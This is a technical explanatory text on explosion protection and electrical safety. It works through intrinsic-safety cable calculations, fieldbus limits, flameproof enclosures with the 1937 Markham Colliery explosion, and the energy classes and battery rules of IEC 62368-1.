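The power in the load is zero when r is zero, because a short circuit has no voltage across it, and approaches zero when r is very large, because little current flows. It peaks at r = R, where P = V²/4R and the load has 14 volts across it and carries 47 milliamperes. The barrier can reach 28 volts or 93 milliamperes, but not both at once.

In *How to calculate an Intrinsically Safe loop approval* (2020), Gary Friend, sales director of the South African supplier Extech Safety Systems, works through a loop with a 28-volt source, a transmitter and a typical instrument cable. For hydrogen, the source may have up to 83 nanofarads and 4.2 millihenries connected to it. The transmitter accounts for 20 of those nanofarads. The other transmitter figures below are typical values.

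| Quantity | Barrier's limit | Transmitter | Left for the cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 28 V | Accepts 30 V | – |
| Current | 93 mA | Accepts 200 mA | – |
| Power | 0.65 W | Accepts 0.9 W | – |
| Capacitance | 83 nF | 20 nF | 63 nF |
| Inductance | 4.2 mH | 0.01 mH | 4.19 mH |

Friend's cable has 95 nanofarads per kilometre, so it reaches the 63-nanofarad limit at about 660 metres. An inductance of 1 millihenry per kilometre would allow about 4.2 kilometres, so capacitance sets the maximum length. Hexagon's *Calculating Maximum Permissible Length of Cable A* describes engineering software that works out a maximum length separately for resistance, inductance and capacitance, then takes the shortest.

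An engineer who doesn't know the cable's properties can measure a sample or use the default values in the installation standard, IEC 60079-14. *Type of Protection "Intrinsic Safety"*, by the German sensor and barrier manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, gives these defaults as 200 nanofarads and 1 millihenry per kilometre. With the default capacitance, the maximum cable length falls from 660 metres to 315.

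### Where the 83 nanofarads come from

A barrier's Co comes from a table in IEC 60079-11, based on spark tests, and depends only on the voltage, the gas group and the safety factor. According to Friend, many people mistakenly think that the barrier's design determines it. For any linear 28-volt source for hydrogen at ia or ib, the designer multiplies 28 volts by the safety factor of 1.5 and finds the largest capacitance that the table permits at 42 volts, which is 83 nanofarads.

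The limit falls steeply as voltage rises. At 30 volts it is 66 nanofarads, which would shorten Friend's cable from 660 metres to about 480. Level ic does not require the safety factor, so the limit for a 28-volt source is 272 nanofarads, more than three times the limit with the factor applied.

Lo comes from the standard's curve for inductive circuits. For hydrogen, the stored energy is a constant 40 microjoules along much of this curve. Multiplying 93 milliamperes by the safety factor gives 140 milliamperes. A coil carrying that current stores 40 microjoules when its inductance is 4.1 millihenries, close to the certified 4.2.

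These limits can change when a committee revises the table. Friend reports that new tests in Germany led to stricter capacitance limits from 2002, which cut the limit for a 28-volt source from 130 nanofarads to 83. The old limit would have allowed his loop about 1,160 metres of cable. A loop built in the late 1990s with a kilometre of cable would now fail the check when the plant's owner replaces the control system and fits new isolators, although the cable, transmitter and gas are the same. Those older loops presumably always had less margin than their designers believed.

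Friend suggests reclassifying the area as zone 2, if possible, and using level ic, which would leave 252 nanofarads for the cable. Treating the gas as Group IIB instead of IIC would raise the limit to 650 nanofarads. But hydrogen belongs to IIC regardless of cable length, and zone 2 is correct only if gas is rarely present. Reclassifying an area just to make a cable pass weakens the protection even if the equipment stays the same.

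### Capacitance and inductance together

Laboratories measured the capacitance limits on circuits with almost no inductance, and the inductance limits on circuits with no added capacitance. A real loop has both, and both can feed the same spark. Pepperl+Fuchs says people misunderstood Co and Lo for many years, until the 2007 edition of IEC 60079-14 clarified their meaning.

That edition introduced the "50% rule", which distinguishes inductance and capacitance spread along a cable from the "lumped" kind concentrated in components. If the lumped inductance in the field devices is more than 1% of Lo and their lumped capacitance is more than 1% of Co, the designer must halve both limits. The cable doesn't count towards the 1% thresholds, but it still counts towards the halved limits.

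In Friend's loop, 1% of Co is 0.83 nanofarads and 1% of Lo is 42 microhenries. The transmitter's capacitance, 20 nanofarads, is above the first threshold, but its inductance, 10 microhenries, is below the second, so the full limits apply. If another transmitter had the same capacitance but an inductance of 50 microhenries, Co would fall to 41.5 nanofarads, leaving 21.5 for the cable and reducing its maximum length from 660 metres to about 225.

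The real hazard would not jump like this as the inductance passed 42 microhenries. The rule is a simple approximation that errs on the safe side in many loops, and its main advantage is that an engineer can apply it using only the certificates.

At low voltages, halving Co may not be enough. Pepperl+Fuchs gives an example of a 10.5-volt source with a Co of 2.41 microfarads. Halving leaves 1.2 microfarads, but IEC 60079-25, the standard for complete intrinsically safe systems, limited the reduced value to 0.6 microfarads for Group IIC and 1 microfarad for IIB. The level sensor has a capacitance of 0.3 microfarads and its 200 metres of cable add 0.04, so the loop still passes.

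Pepperl+Fuchs takes these details from the 2013 edition of the installation standard and the 2010 edition of the system standard. The current edition of IEC 60079-25, from September 2025, still has a clause on the effect of combined lumped capacitance and inductance. The 2023 edition of IEC 60079-11 makes clear that manufacturers must consider the combination inside a device as well as at its terminals. It allows an assessment showing that the safety factor holds with both capacitance and inductance present. If the certified values already cover the combination, the certificate or other documentation must state this.

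### Sources that are not simple resistors

The barrier is a linear source, so its terminal voltage falls in a straight line from 28 volts to zero as the current rises from zero to 93 milliamperes. An engineer can recognise a linear source from its certificate because Po is a quarter of the product of Uo and Io.

Some supplies use transistors to limit the current instead. They can hold the full voltage until the current reaches its limit, which gives them a rectangular output. A rectangular source of 28 volts and 93 milliamperes could deliver up to 2.6 watts, four times as much as the barrier. The tables for Co and Lo assume a linear source, so using them for this one would be unsafe.

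For such sources, IEC 60079-25 has a graphical method from PTB. The designer plots the source's voltage against its current on a chart for a particular gas group and inductance, which also shows limit curves for various capacitances. The source's line must not cross the solid curve for the chosen capacitance, and the point given by Uo and Io must lie below a matching dashed curve.

Pepperl+Fuchs demonstrates the method by plotting a 22-volt, 97-milliampere source on the hydrogen chart for 2 millihenries. The point lies above the dashed 100-nanofarad curve but below the 70-nanofarad curve, so the loop may have 70 nanofarads and 2 millihenries. The 50% rule is unnecessary because the charts already account for capacitance and inductance together.

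### Two sources in one loop

Two barriers that are each safe for hydrogen can ignite it when joined. If two of the 28-volt barriers feed the same pair of wires in parallel, their currents add up to 187 milliamperes, which is above the limit for hydrogen at 28 volts even without the safety factor. If they are in series, their voltages add up to 56 volts, which is beyond the end of the table for hydrogen. Yet each barrier would pass if an engineer checked it against the transmitter separately.

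The designer must first replace the sources with one equivalent source, then find new values of Co and Lo for it. Pepperl+Fuchs works through an example with two linear sources, one of 10 volts and 10 milliamperes and the other of 20 volts and 20 milliamperes. The installation standard gives a quick rule that overestimates the combined output, while the system standard has the designer calculate it from each source's internal resistance, which is 1,000 ohms for both sources.

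| Connection | Installation standard | System standard |
|---|---|---|
| Series | 30 V, 20 mA, 150 mW | 30 V, 15 mA, 112.5 mW |
| Parallel | 20 V, 30 mA, 150 mW | 15 V, 30 mA, 112.5 mW |

The two sources can deliver only 25 and 100 milliwatts separately, so the quick rule overestimates their power in parallel, an error on the safe side. If the designer doesn't know how a fault might connect the sources, the calculation has to cover both series and parallel connections.

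A combination of sources normally reaches only level ib, even if each source is ia, so zone 0 circuits may not have more than one source unless a certifier has approved the combination. The graphical method allows only one non-linear source in the circuit, and it covers only sparks, not the damage one source might do by driving current back into another.

Plants often run many loops through a single multicore cable, and damage such as crushing could also connect their sources. IEC 60079-25 therefore sorts multicore cables into types A, B and C. Friend notes that designers may treat types A and B as free from such faults. For type C, they must consider short circuits between the loops.

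### Fixed limits for fieldbus and Ethernet

These calculations become impractical on a fieldbus, where one pair of wires carries both power and data to many instruments. The communication standard allows up to 32 devices on one cable. Every time someone added or replaced a device, an engineer would have to repeat the check for the whole cable.

PTB developed an alternative called FISCO, the Fieldbus Intrinsically Safe Concept. PTB's engineers ran ignition tests on power supplies, cables and devices connected together. They found that up to 1,000 metres of cable did not affect the circuit's safety if the cable's properties were within a certain range. Designers can therefore use the current limits for resistive circuits, which are higher than those for inductive circuits.

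FISCO replaces the sums with fixed limits on the parts. A circuit has one power supply, with an output voltage between 14 and 17.5 volts. Each device may have at most 5 nanofarads of capacitance and 10 microhenries of inductance. The cable must have 45 to 200 nanofarads of capacitance and 0.4 to 1 millihenry of inductance per kilometre. The engineer then only has to confirm that every part meets the FISCO rules and check the cable lengths.

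In exchange, FISCO restricts the choice of devices. Friend's transmitter could not be a FISCO device because its capacitance is four times the limit, although it is safe in his own loop. Current is also limited. Pepperl+Fuchs says that intrinsically safe supplies usually provide about 100 milliamperes, enough for four to eight devices. Where plants need more, engineers often protect the main cable by another method and limit the energy only in the short branches to each instrument.

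FISCO is almost the only approach used for fieldbus in Europe, according to Pepperl+Fuchs, while North American plants mainly use entity parameters.

Ethernet-APL, a newer technology, carries Ethernet data and power over a single pair of wires. Its intrinsically safe version follows the 2-WISE (2-wire intrinsically safe Ethernet) rules, which build on FISCO's approach of fixed limits. Each link connects only two devices, such as a switch and an instrument, so each switch port supplies one instrument instead of several. A link can be up to 200 metres long. The September 2025 edition of IEC 60079-25 includes 2-WISE in a binding annex, with separate rules for links that carry power and links that carry only data.

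### Why the certificates can be combined

The barrier's manufacturer guarantees that its output will not exceed 28 volts, 93 milliamperes or 0.65 watts, and that its sparks will not ignite hydrogen if the installer connects no more than the stated capacitance and inductance. The transmitter's manufacturer guarantees that the device will add no more than 20 nanofarads to the circuit and will not overheat, provided that its supply stays within 30 volts, 200 milliamperes and 0.9 watts. The five checks confirm that each guarantee meets the condition attached to the other.

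The proof is compositional, meaning it establishes the safety of the whole circuit from limits on each part. The engineer doesn't need to know how the transmitter measures pressure, what software it runs or how it might fail, because any failure within the certificate's assumptions leaves the transmitter's stored energy below the stated limit. The engineer could also replace the barrier with a galvanic isolator, which separates the two circuits electrically and does not depend on an earth connection for safety. The transmitter and cable need no new assessment as long as the isolator's output parameters are no higher than the barrier's and its Co and Lo are no lower.

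This works because the parts interact in only a few ways. The wires are the only route for electrical energy between them, and the cable's capacitance adds to the transmitter's. Reducing the voltage, current or energy storage never makes the circuit less safe, so checking the worst-case value of each is enough. The 50% rule and the calculations for several sources cover cases where the values on separate certificates do not combine so simply.

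The reasoning also requires that the transmitter only consume energy. An instrument with its own battery could send power back into the cable, and Friend warns that connecting an uncertified active device to a barrier is not safe. The standard exempts "simple apparatus", such as switches, resistors and thermocouples, from certification. A source qualifies only if it produces no more than 1.5 volts, 100 milliamperes and 25 milliwatts. Someone still has to consider heat. According to Pepperl+Fuchs, a simple component with a surface of at least 20 square millimetres can have temperature class T4 without further calculation if it receives no more than 1 watt in surroundings of up to 80°C. The barrier's 0.65 watts meets this limit. A potentiometer needs more care, since all the power might go into a small stretch of its resistive track.

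Passing the five checks doesn't mean the loop will work. When a transmitter signals at its maximum of 20 milliamperes, the barrier's 300-ohm resistor drops 6 volts and the cable drops more. The higher limits for level ic would allow about 2.6 kilometres of cable in Friend's loop, and the voltage left for the transmitter would probably become the limiting factor. Engineers calculate that voltage separately, using normal operating values instead of the certified worst cases.

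## Flameproof enclosures compared with limited energy

The 28-volt barrier can supply a pressure transmitter, but its 0.65 watts would not run a pump. Mines and chemical plants also need motors, switches and lights in places where gas may be present. Engineers often put these in a flameproof enclosure, a heavy casing that lets gas in. If a spark ignites the gas inside, the casing withstands the explosion and cools the escaping gas so that it cannot ignite the gas outside.

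A flameproof enclosure also limits the consequences of any spark inside it, whichever wire or contact is the source, as long as the casing keeps its strength and its joints stay narrow.

### Letting the explosion happen

In the 1920s, Hibberd explained in *Investigation of the Risks of Explosion in the Operation of Flame-Proof Mining Apparatus* why keeping gas out of a casing was impractical in mines. A casing warms up while the machine runs, and when it cools, the air inside contracts and draws in air from the mine, along with any methane. Seals also rot in the damp, and electricians have to open the casing for repairs.

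The highest pressure Hibberd cites for a methane explosion in a closed vessel is 108 pounds per square inch, which on a cover 30 centimetres square is a force equal to the weight of nearly seven tonnes. The gas, at about 2,000°C, escapes through the joint between the cover and the body, where two broad metal faces called flanges lie a fraction of a millimetre apart. The flanges cool the gas as it passes between them, and the jet cools further as it mixes with the cold gas outside. If the jet cools enough, it doesn't ignite that gas, for the same reason that a weak spark doesn't.

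Hibberd tested this by filling a switch casing with coal gas and air, surrounding it with the same kind of mixture and blowing a fuse inside. With flanges 1.75 inches broad, a gap of 0.64 millimetres stopped the explosion from spreading. A gap of about 1.4 millimetres let it through, and the blast wrecked the test chamber. When he repeated the tests in open air, he saw flames, often blue, emerge from gaps that had proved safe. A visible flame therefore does not prove that a gap is dangerous, and Thornton had said the same about sparks.

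### Measuring the safe gap

The safe gap used to sort gases into groups is formally called the maximum experimental safe gap. In the standard test, a joint 25 millimetres broad must stop the explosion ten times. Phillips's *A Comparison of 'Standard' Methods for the Determination of Maximum Experimental Safe Gap* gives older European values within 7% of those listed earlier.

Manufacturers must keep gaps well below these figures. The Institution of Post Office Electrical Engineers (1958) describes British rules that allowed a gap of 0.016 inches, or 0.41 millimetres, in a one-inch joint for common petroleum vapours. That is less than half of Phillips's figure of 0.96 millimetres for propane. The margin allows for the explosion forcing the joint open. Phillips reports that some early British measurements were wrong because the clamps on the test vessel distorted under pressure and the flanges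 sprang apart.

The measured safe gap also depends on the apparatus. An American test vessel gave 0.30 millimetres for diethyl ether, while European vessels gave 0.87. The American figure would move ether from Group IIB to IIC. Phillips attributes the difference to the small closed chamber that received the escaping gas in the American vessel. The hot jet heated and compressed the gas there, which would not happen in the open air around a machine.

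Acetylene usually behaved like hydrogen in European tests, with a safe gap of about 0.3 millimetres, but some experiments gave values as low as 0.05. Phillips mentions ignitions through gaps too small to measure and suggests that acetylene decomposes on particles of carbon. A narrow joint gives little assurance against a gas that can ignite in this way.

### Comparing the two methods

| | Limited energy | Flameproof enclosure |
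|---|---|---|
| Power available | Usually a few watts at most | No fixed limit |
| If gas reaches a spark | The gas does not ignite | The gas explodes inside the casing |
| Opening live equipment in gas | Generally acceptable | Dangerous |
| Main cost | Design and certification | Heavy casings and accurate joints |
| What can defeat it | Excess voltage or a lost earth connection | A missing bolt, dirt or corrosion in a joint |

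The decisive difference is the power each method allows. Even the 30-volt mine circuit described earlier can deliver only about 3.5 watts, while a 50-kilowatt coal-cutting motor needs about 14,000 times as much. A flameproof casing can hold such a motor because its protection depends on the strength of the gas explosion, which is the same whether a telephone or a motor ignites the gas. The British definition, however, assumes that the equipment stays within its electrical rating and recognised overloads.

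Flameproof protection does not depend on the circuit's power, so a low-power device in a flameproof casing needs as much care as a motor. *Flameproof Information*, a British guide to mining and industrial telephones, warns that a bell circuit in such a casing is as dangerous as a mains supply if the precautions lapse. Workers must disconnect the equipment before opening it, clean the flanges, tighten the screws evenly and check the gap with a feeler gauge, a thin metal strip of known thickness. The gaps are about 0.005 inches, so a small piece of grit matters. By contrast, a broken wire in an intrinsically safe circuit is harmless.

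British law required mine telephones to be intrinsically safe. According to the Institution of Post Office Electrical Engineers, the main reason was that the telephone system had to keep up with the moving coal face without the cabling needing undue attention.

The guide adds that users often notice faults in intrinsically safe equipment because the telephone stops working properly. A dirty flameproof joint can go unnoticed because it does not affect the equipment inside. However, the idle diodes in an intrinsically safe circuit's Zener barrier can also fail unnoticed.

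On one of Hibberd's switch casings, a bolt hole ran through to the inside, so leaving out that bolt gave flame a direct path out, however good the flanges were. A smaller box attached to the same casing relied on a narrow flange and a cotton gasket. The pair passed one or two tests, then the gasket burned through and the gas outside exploded violently. Hibberd thought that the explosion in the casing had compressed the gas in the smaller box before it ignited, which raised the pressure there.

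In 1914, Thomas Watts compared an enclosed bell with an ordinary bell modified by putting a condenser across its contacts, and he preferred the modified bell. The enclosed bell kept gas out with a rubber joint and a plug of vaseline around the moving part that worked the hammer. Watts expected the vaseline to melt and run out underground. He argued that the condenser reduced wear on the contacts and could be added to existing bells cheaply. He also thought tampering would not affect the modified bell, whereas removing the enclosed bell's casing "immediately destroys its effectiveness". He overstated this last point, because someone could disconnect the condenser.

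### Markham Colliery, 1937

On 21 January 1937, an explosion at Markham Colliery in Derbyshire killed nine men. Felton (1937), in *Report on the Causes of and Circumstances attending the Explosion*, traced it to an electric coal-cutter. The machine was ten years old and its design had no flameproof certificate, though the law did not require one.

Two days earlier, an electrician had removed the cover from the compartment that held the cutter's switch. He told the inquest that he had wiped the joint faces with a rag, refitted the cover and tightened the studs. He checked the top of the joint with a feeler gauge but only ran his fingers along the bottom, because a plate under the machine prevented proper measurement there. Felton concluded that the heavy cover had probably scraped up coal and dirt from the floor and trapped them in the bottom corner.

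Shortly after two in the afternoon, men nearby saw a flash from the cutter. One of its crew told them that "a blue flame" had come out of its side. Two of the men told him to leave the machine alone or fetch an electrician, who was less than 300 yards away. The machineman said he would "try it again". The explosion followed at about 2.40. Felton could not establish exactly what the crew had done, but thought it reasonable to assume that switching the machine on or off had caused a second flash, and that by then explosive gas surrounded it.

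Investigators sent the machine to the government testing station at Buxton. They recreated the gap with 3/16-inch steel packing and exploded gas inside the compartment, which ignited the gas outside. When they removed the packing and bolted the cover tight, the gas outside did not ignite. If the packing was 3/16 of an inch thick, the gap was about four times the safe gap for methane.

The uncertified casing therefore worked in the test when its joint was clean, but failed when there was some dirt in one corner. Felton blamed the design as well as the electrician, because it prevented a proper check. He noted that much newer machines had the same problem and asked manufacturers to make joints that people could inspect in place.

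Other safeguards failed that afternoon. Gas had probably built up quickly from a break in the roof, and the ventilation did not clear it from the corner where the cutter stood. The crew carried no gas detector. One of the colliery's automatic detectors hung somewhere nearby, but Felton could not tell when it had given its warning or whether the crew had seen it.

### Defects in service

Later cases show the same weakness. NSW Resources' *Unsafe Flameproof Enclosure*, an alert from the mining regulator in New South Wales, describes a shuttle car that returned to a mine after an overhaul with three unused cable entries open. Each hole was 45 millimetres across, about 40 times the safe gap for methane. Inspections at the workshop and the mine both missed them, and the car ran in a hazardous area for six weeks. NSW Resources' *Failure of explosion-protection characteristics of flameproof equipment*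 describes a flameproof alternator that had been in service for several months with a plastic plug in a cable entry.

MSHA, the American regulator, reports a related problem in *Rebuilt Explosion-Proof Enclosures of Motor Assemblies*. Inspectors found rebuilt motors that differed from their approved drawings. These notices describe individual cases, so they show how enclosures fail but not how often.

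The Energy Institute's *Investigation into the ignition risks due to the ageing effects* (2020) studied the question more systematically, using a questionnaire, surveys of six sites and laboratory tests. It concludes that there seems to be little evidence that ageing equipment carries an additional ignition risk. That is mildly reassuring, but the samples were small, and the engineer on site could examine working equipment only from the outside, where dirt like that at Markham would be hard to find.

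The study left intrinsically safe equipment out of the site surveys and tests, partly because plants replace it more often and partly because an inspector might not recognise ageing in it without detailed drawings and certification reports. An inspector can see a corroded flange, but a wrong resistor looks much like the right one. The study therefore cannot show which method holds up better in service.

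### Motors and other forms of protection

Other methods are designed to keep gas away from sparks or to prevent sparks. Pressurisation fills a casing with clean air or inert gas at slightly above the outside pressure, and encapsulation embeds the parts in a solid compound such as resin. The increased safety method applies to equipment that does not normally spark, and uses construction that makes sparks and overheating unlikely.

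Cost pushes operators towards these methods for the largest machines. Britain's Health and Safety Executive covers motors above 1,000 volts in *High voltage electric motors for use in hazardous atmospheres* (2010). It explains that large flameproof motors are very expensive, because the casing must withstand an explosion, and are not common offshore. Most large high-voltage motors are in zone 2, where operators usually choose "non-sparking" motors, which are essentially standard motors modified to make sparks less likely.

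HSE records six incidents, five of them explosions, in non-sparking motors running at 6,600 volts or more in Britain between 1984 and 1991. In the explosions, gas had entered as the motor cooled or by other routes, such as lubricating oil shared with the machine it drove. Another motor exploded offshore in 2003 when operators started it. Its certificate required a system to keep gas out or flush it out, but nobody had fitted one.

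The 1985 standard for these motors covered some sources of sparks, but it did not mention that stray currents could cause sparks in the rotor, the part that turns, or recognise sparks on the stationary windings. Later standards added tests for both. HSE warns that flushing the casing before start-up does not protect against sparks from the windings while the motor runs. A flameproof casing would have protected against both kinds of spark before anyone had identified them. This is a strong reason to keep using containment where limiting the energy is impossible, even though containment depends on clean joints and tight bolts.

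### Switching off a spark

Engineers have also tried to get more power from intrinsically safe circuits. A resistor must limit the current all the time, because a spark could happen at any moment. Power-i allows more power in normal use and cuts the supply electronically when a spark begins, which it detects from the change in the circuit's voltage and current.

The energy a supply puts into a spark is the spark's power multiplied by its duration. A spark that draws 20 watts for a millisecond receives 20 millijoules, about 70 times methane's minimum ignition energy of 0.28 millijoules. If the electronics stop the spark after 10 microseconds, it receives 0.2 millijoules, which is below that minimum. In hydrogen, they would have to stop the same spark in less than a microsecond. These figures leave out energy stored in the cable and heat lost to the contacts.

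A longer cable leaves the electronics less time to react to a spark. An electrical change travels through a cable at about 200 metres per microsecond. If a spark occurs 500 metres from the supply, the change takes 2.5 microseconds to reach the detector, and the cut-off takes another 2.5 microseconds to reach the spark.

The specification for Power-i systems, published by IEC (2015), covers supplies of up to 40 volts direct current. The European edition limits protection level ib circuits for Group IIC gases, such as hydrogen, to 32 volts. The specification excludes level ia and software-controlled circuits.

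Power-i makes intrinsic safety depend on an active safeguard. The barrier's resistor limits the current without detecting anything, but a Power-i supply has to detect every dangerous spark and switch off in time. Its designers therefore have to consider which sparks the detector might miss, as well as which components might fail.

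## Energy classes for consumer electronics in IEC 62368-1

Laptops, televisions and phone chargers can shock or burn people or set fire to a house. IEC 62368-1, the international safety standard for this equipment, sorts each energy source in a product into one of three classes according to how much harm it can do. The class determines how many safeguards the manufacturer must put between the source and a person. Class 1 sources need none because they are too weak to hurt anyone.

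### Hazard-based safety engineering

The method behind the classes grew out of work at Hewlett-Packard in the 1990s. Like Haddon, its developers treated injury as a transfer of energy to the body. The designer finds every energy source in the product, works out how the energy could reach a person, and puts a safeguard on that path. According to the trade magazine Electronic Design, the designer can instead keep the source too weak to cause pain or injury.

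IEC 62368-1 replaced two older standards, IEC 60065 for audio and video equipment and IEC 60950-1 for computers and office machines. Power Systems Design, another trade magazine, describes the older approach as incident-based, meaning that a committee would add a rule after a product hurt somebody. Like any list of past failures, these rules may not cover new products or new kinds of accidents.

The European Computer Manufacturers Association published a hazard-based standard in 1999. The IEC's working group used the 2002 final draft of that standard's second edition as the main reference for IEC 62368-1, first published in 2010.

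Ecma International (2013), as the manufacturers' association is now called, found the basis of IEC 62368-1 "quite different" from that of IEC 60950-1. But IEC's *Audio/video, information and communication technology equipment* (2025), a companion report that explains the standard, says that the committee did not intend a significant change in safety philosophy and that the main reason for the new standard was that computers and home electronics were merging. Many of the numerical limits carried over. For example, IEC 60950-1 already treated 60 volts of direct current as safe to touch.

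The transition has been slow. According to *Certification Impact Analysis* (2023) by UL Solutions, an American testing company, the first three editions let manufacturers use components certified under the old standards. The fourth edition, published in May 2023, ended this. On 15 February 2027, European standards bodies will withdraw the versions it replaces.

### The three classes

The fourth edition of IEC 62368-1, *Audio/video, information and communication technology equipment* (2023), defines the energy classes by their effects. A person may feel a class 1 source without pain, a class 2 source causes pain but no injury, and a class 3 source causes injury. For fire, a class 1 source is unlikely to ignite anything, a class 2 source may start a fire that grows only to a limited extent, and a class 3 source is likely to start one that spreads rapidly.

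The table gives the main limits for electrical and power sources and one example for each of the other types. The alternating-current limits are root-mean-square values at mains frequency.

| Energy source | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical, direct current | Up to 60 V or 2 mA | Up to 120 V or 25 mA | Above both class 2 limits |
| Electrical, alternating current | Up to 30 V or 0.5 mA | Up to 50 V or 5 mA | Above both class 2 limits |
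| Power available to start a fire | Up to 15 W after 3 seconds | Up to 100 W after 5 seconds | More than 100 W after 5 seconds |
| Mechanical: mass of equipment that could tip over | Up to 7 kg | Up to 25 kg | More than 25 kg |
| Thermal: surface held for over a minute | Up to 48°C | Up to 58°C | Above 58°C |
| Radiation: sound from a personal music player | Up to 85 dB | Up to 100 dB | Above 100 dB |

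An electrical source is class 1 if it meets either the voltage limit or the current limit. According to a summary by IEEE 802, the committee responsible for Ethernet standards, a source above 60 volts still counts as class 1 if it cannot drive more than 2 milliamperes. The voltage limit relies on the body's resistance. At 60 volts, the current stays below 2 milliamperes only if the body and its contacts have a resistance of at least 30,000 ohms, which requires dry skin and a small area of contact. According to the same summary, IEC 61140, a general standard on electric shock, permits 60 volts only in those conditions and 15 volts elsewhere. IEC 62368-1 does not cover equipment for wet areas indoors.

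The power classes are based on the maximum power a circuit can deliver, with the worst load or a fault in the supply. The wait of three or five seconds before measurement allows for start-up surges. This is reasonable for plastic, which takes time to heat up, but not for gas, which a spark can ignite in well under a second. A laptop charger that supplies 3.25 amperes at 20 volts is safe to touch, but in Cawley's tests methane ignited in half of the runs at 3.13 amperes and the same voltage. IEC 62368-1 excludes use in explosive atmospheres.

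None of the limits marks a point below which everyone is safe. IEC notes that the threshold for pain or injury varies with age, health and skin, and for some energy sources is lower in lighter people. The electrical and thermal classes are based on how the body responds, while those for fire, mechanical energy and radiation are based on experience and older safety standards. The class 1 limits are therefore levels that a committee judged tolerable, on a scale where risk rises gradually.

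### How many safeguards each person needs

The standard distinguishes three kinds of people. A skilled person has training or experience in the technology. An instructed person has learned from a skilled person how to avoid particular energy sources, or works under a skilled person's supervision. Everyone else is an ordinary person, including visitors and others who might be near the equipment.

| Person | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
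|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | One safeguard | Two safeguards, or one reinforced safeguard |
| Instructed | None | The person's own precautions | Two safeguards, or one reinforced safeguard |
| Skilled | None | The person's own skill | The person's own skill, sometimes with a barrier |

The number of safeguards required depends on what may happen after a single fault. An ordinary person should not be exposed to pain in normal use or to injury after one fault. One safeguard is enough for a class 2 source because its failure would cause pain but not injury. A class 3 source can injure, so it needs a second safeguard or a single reinforced one, such as a specially tested layer of insulation, which the standard accepts in place of two. Level ib in intrinsic safety is likewise designed to remain safe after one fault.

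The barrier for skilled people guards against involuntary movement. A technician repairing one part of a large machine might be startled and touch a live part behind them, so the manufacturer may have to cover that part even though only technicians go there.

The companion report ranks ways of protecting people. Limiting every source to class 1 comes first and counts as inherently safe design. Safeguards in the equipment come next, then those in the building's wiring, then those people wear, and finally those that depend on behaviour and instructions. The ranking follows a general guide for writers of safety standards, which warns that "even well-designed guards and protective devices can fail or be violated".

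### A laptop and its charger

The figures below are typical of a mid-sized laptop.

| Part | Typical values | Class | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mains input | 230 V alternating current | Electrical 3, power 3 | Reinforced insulation, and a case that contains fire |
| Charger output | 20 V, 3.25 A, 65 W | Electrical 1, power 2 | None against shock; suitable materials and spacing against fire |
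| Battery | Up to 16.8 V, 60 Wh | Electrical 1, power 3 if nothing limits it | Protection circuit, charging limits and a case that contains fire |
| Underside | 52°C | Thermal 2 if held for over a minute | Cooling, insulation or, in some cases, a warning |

The mains is a class 3 source. A person with a resistance of 1,500 ohms who touched it could receive about 150 milliamperes, 30 times the class 2 limit. The charger's case must therefore provide two safeguards, such as two layers of insulation. Two safeguards are also required between the mains and the 20-volt output, because people touch the laptop it powers. A transformer passes power from the mains side to the output side without a direct electrical connection, and the insulation between its windings must be reinforced. If ordinary insulation there broke down, the laptop's metal parts could carry 230 volts.

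Stored energy needs attention here too. A charger often has a capacitor across its mains input to suppress electrical noise. If someone pulls the plug at the peak of the mains cycle, a capacitor of 0.33 microfarads is left holding 325 volts and about 17 millijoules, and the bare pins of the plug are connected to it. The standard requires the voltage to fall to a safe level within two seconds, which for a capacitor of this size means 60 volts. A resistor R across a capacitor C drains it according to

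V = 325 × e^(−t/RC)

so RC can be at most about 1.2 seconds, and the resistor at most about 3.6 million ohms.

The charger's output needs no safeguard against shock, so a laptop can have exposed metal contacts in its charging port. But 65 watts can start a fire if it heats a damaged connector. The gap between shock and fire classes can be much wider in other USB chargers, which may now supply up to 240 watts at 48 volts. That output is class 1 for shock and class 3 for fire.

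To protect against fire, the designer can either show that no single fault is likely to ignite anything, or accept that a part may catch fire and keep the fire from spreading. The second approach uses materials that resist burning, distance from possible ignition points, or a fire enclosure. UL Solutions explains that a product with only class 2 power circuits can meet this option without a fire enclosure. However, the cells of a lithium battery need an enclosure rated V-1 or better unless they are class 1 power sources. In the usual test for V-1, a strip of the plastic must stop burning within 30 seconds after the flame is removed.

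Heat limits depend on how long people touch a surface. A laptop underside at 52°C is class 2 if it rests on someone's legs, and the designer could bring it down to class 1 by making the processor use less power. Plastic that people touch for only a few seconds can reach 77°C and still be class 1, so a charger much hotter than the laptop may need no safeguard.

### Energy inside a lithium-ion battery

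The classes describe the energy a source can deliver to something outside it. A battery can also release energy inside itself, and limiting its output has no effect on that release.

A power bank rated at 20,000 milliampere-hours and 3.7 volts stores 74 watt-hours, or 266 kilojoules. If its USB output supplies 5 volts and 3 amperes, or 15 watts, the output is class 1 for both shock and fire, and a phone would take almost five hours to draw all the energy. But if the battery released the same energy as heat in one minute, the power would average 4.4 kilowatts.

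This can happen because only a thin plastic film separates the two electrodes in each cell. A metal particle left from manufacturing, or damage from a fall, can make a hole in the film, and current then flows inside the cell and heats it. Once the cell is hot enough, its materials react with each other and give off more heat, which speeds up the reactions. Engineers call this thermal runaway, and it can spread from one cell to the next. The battery's protection circuit is outside the cells, so it can disconnect the output but can't interrupt a current inside a cell.

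A 74-watt-hour power bank stores 266 kilojoules, which is enough to do damage. Its cells weigh about a third of a kilogram and need about 1 kilojoule per kilogram to warm by 1°C, so that energy would heat them by about 800°C if none of the heat escaped. The electrolyte, the flammable liquid inside the cells, would add more heat if it burned.

In June 2025, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced a recall of about 1,158,000 Anker PowerCore 10000 power banks, each of which stored roughly 130 kilojoules. Anker had received 19 reports of fires and explosions, including two minor burns and 11 cases of property damage. That is about one report for every 61,000 power banks sold, though some owners probably didn't report failures. A laboratory would need to test about 180,000 of them, over years of use, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure, so testing a few samples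 before certification can't be relied on to find a defect this rare.

IEC 62368-1 therefore has separate rules for batteries. Cells must meet their own safety standards, chargers must stay within the cells' voltage, current and temperature limits, and equipment with a lithium battery must pass a drop test. These rules make failure less likely. Only the fire enclosure limits what happens after a failure, much as a flameproof casing does. A flameproof casing must withstand an actual explosion in a test, but the V-1 grade only describes how a strip of plastic burns after exposure to a small flame, so it doesn't show that a case can contain a battery in thermal runaway.

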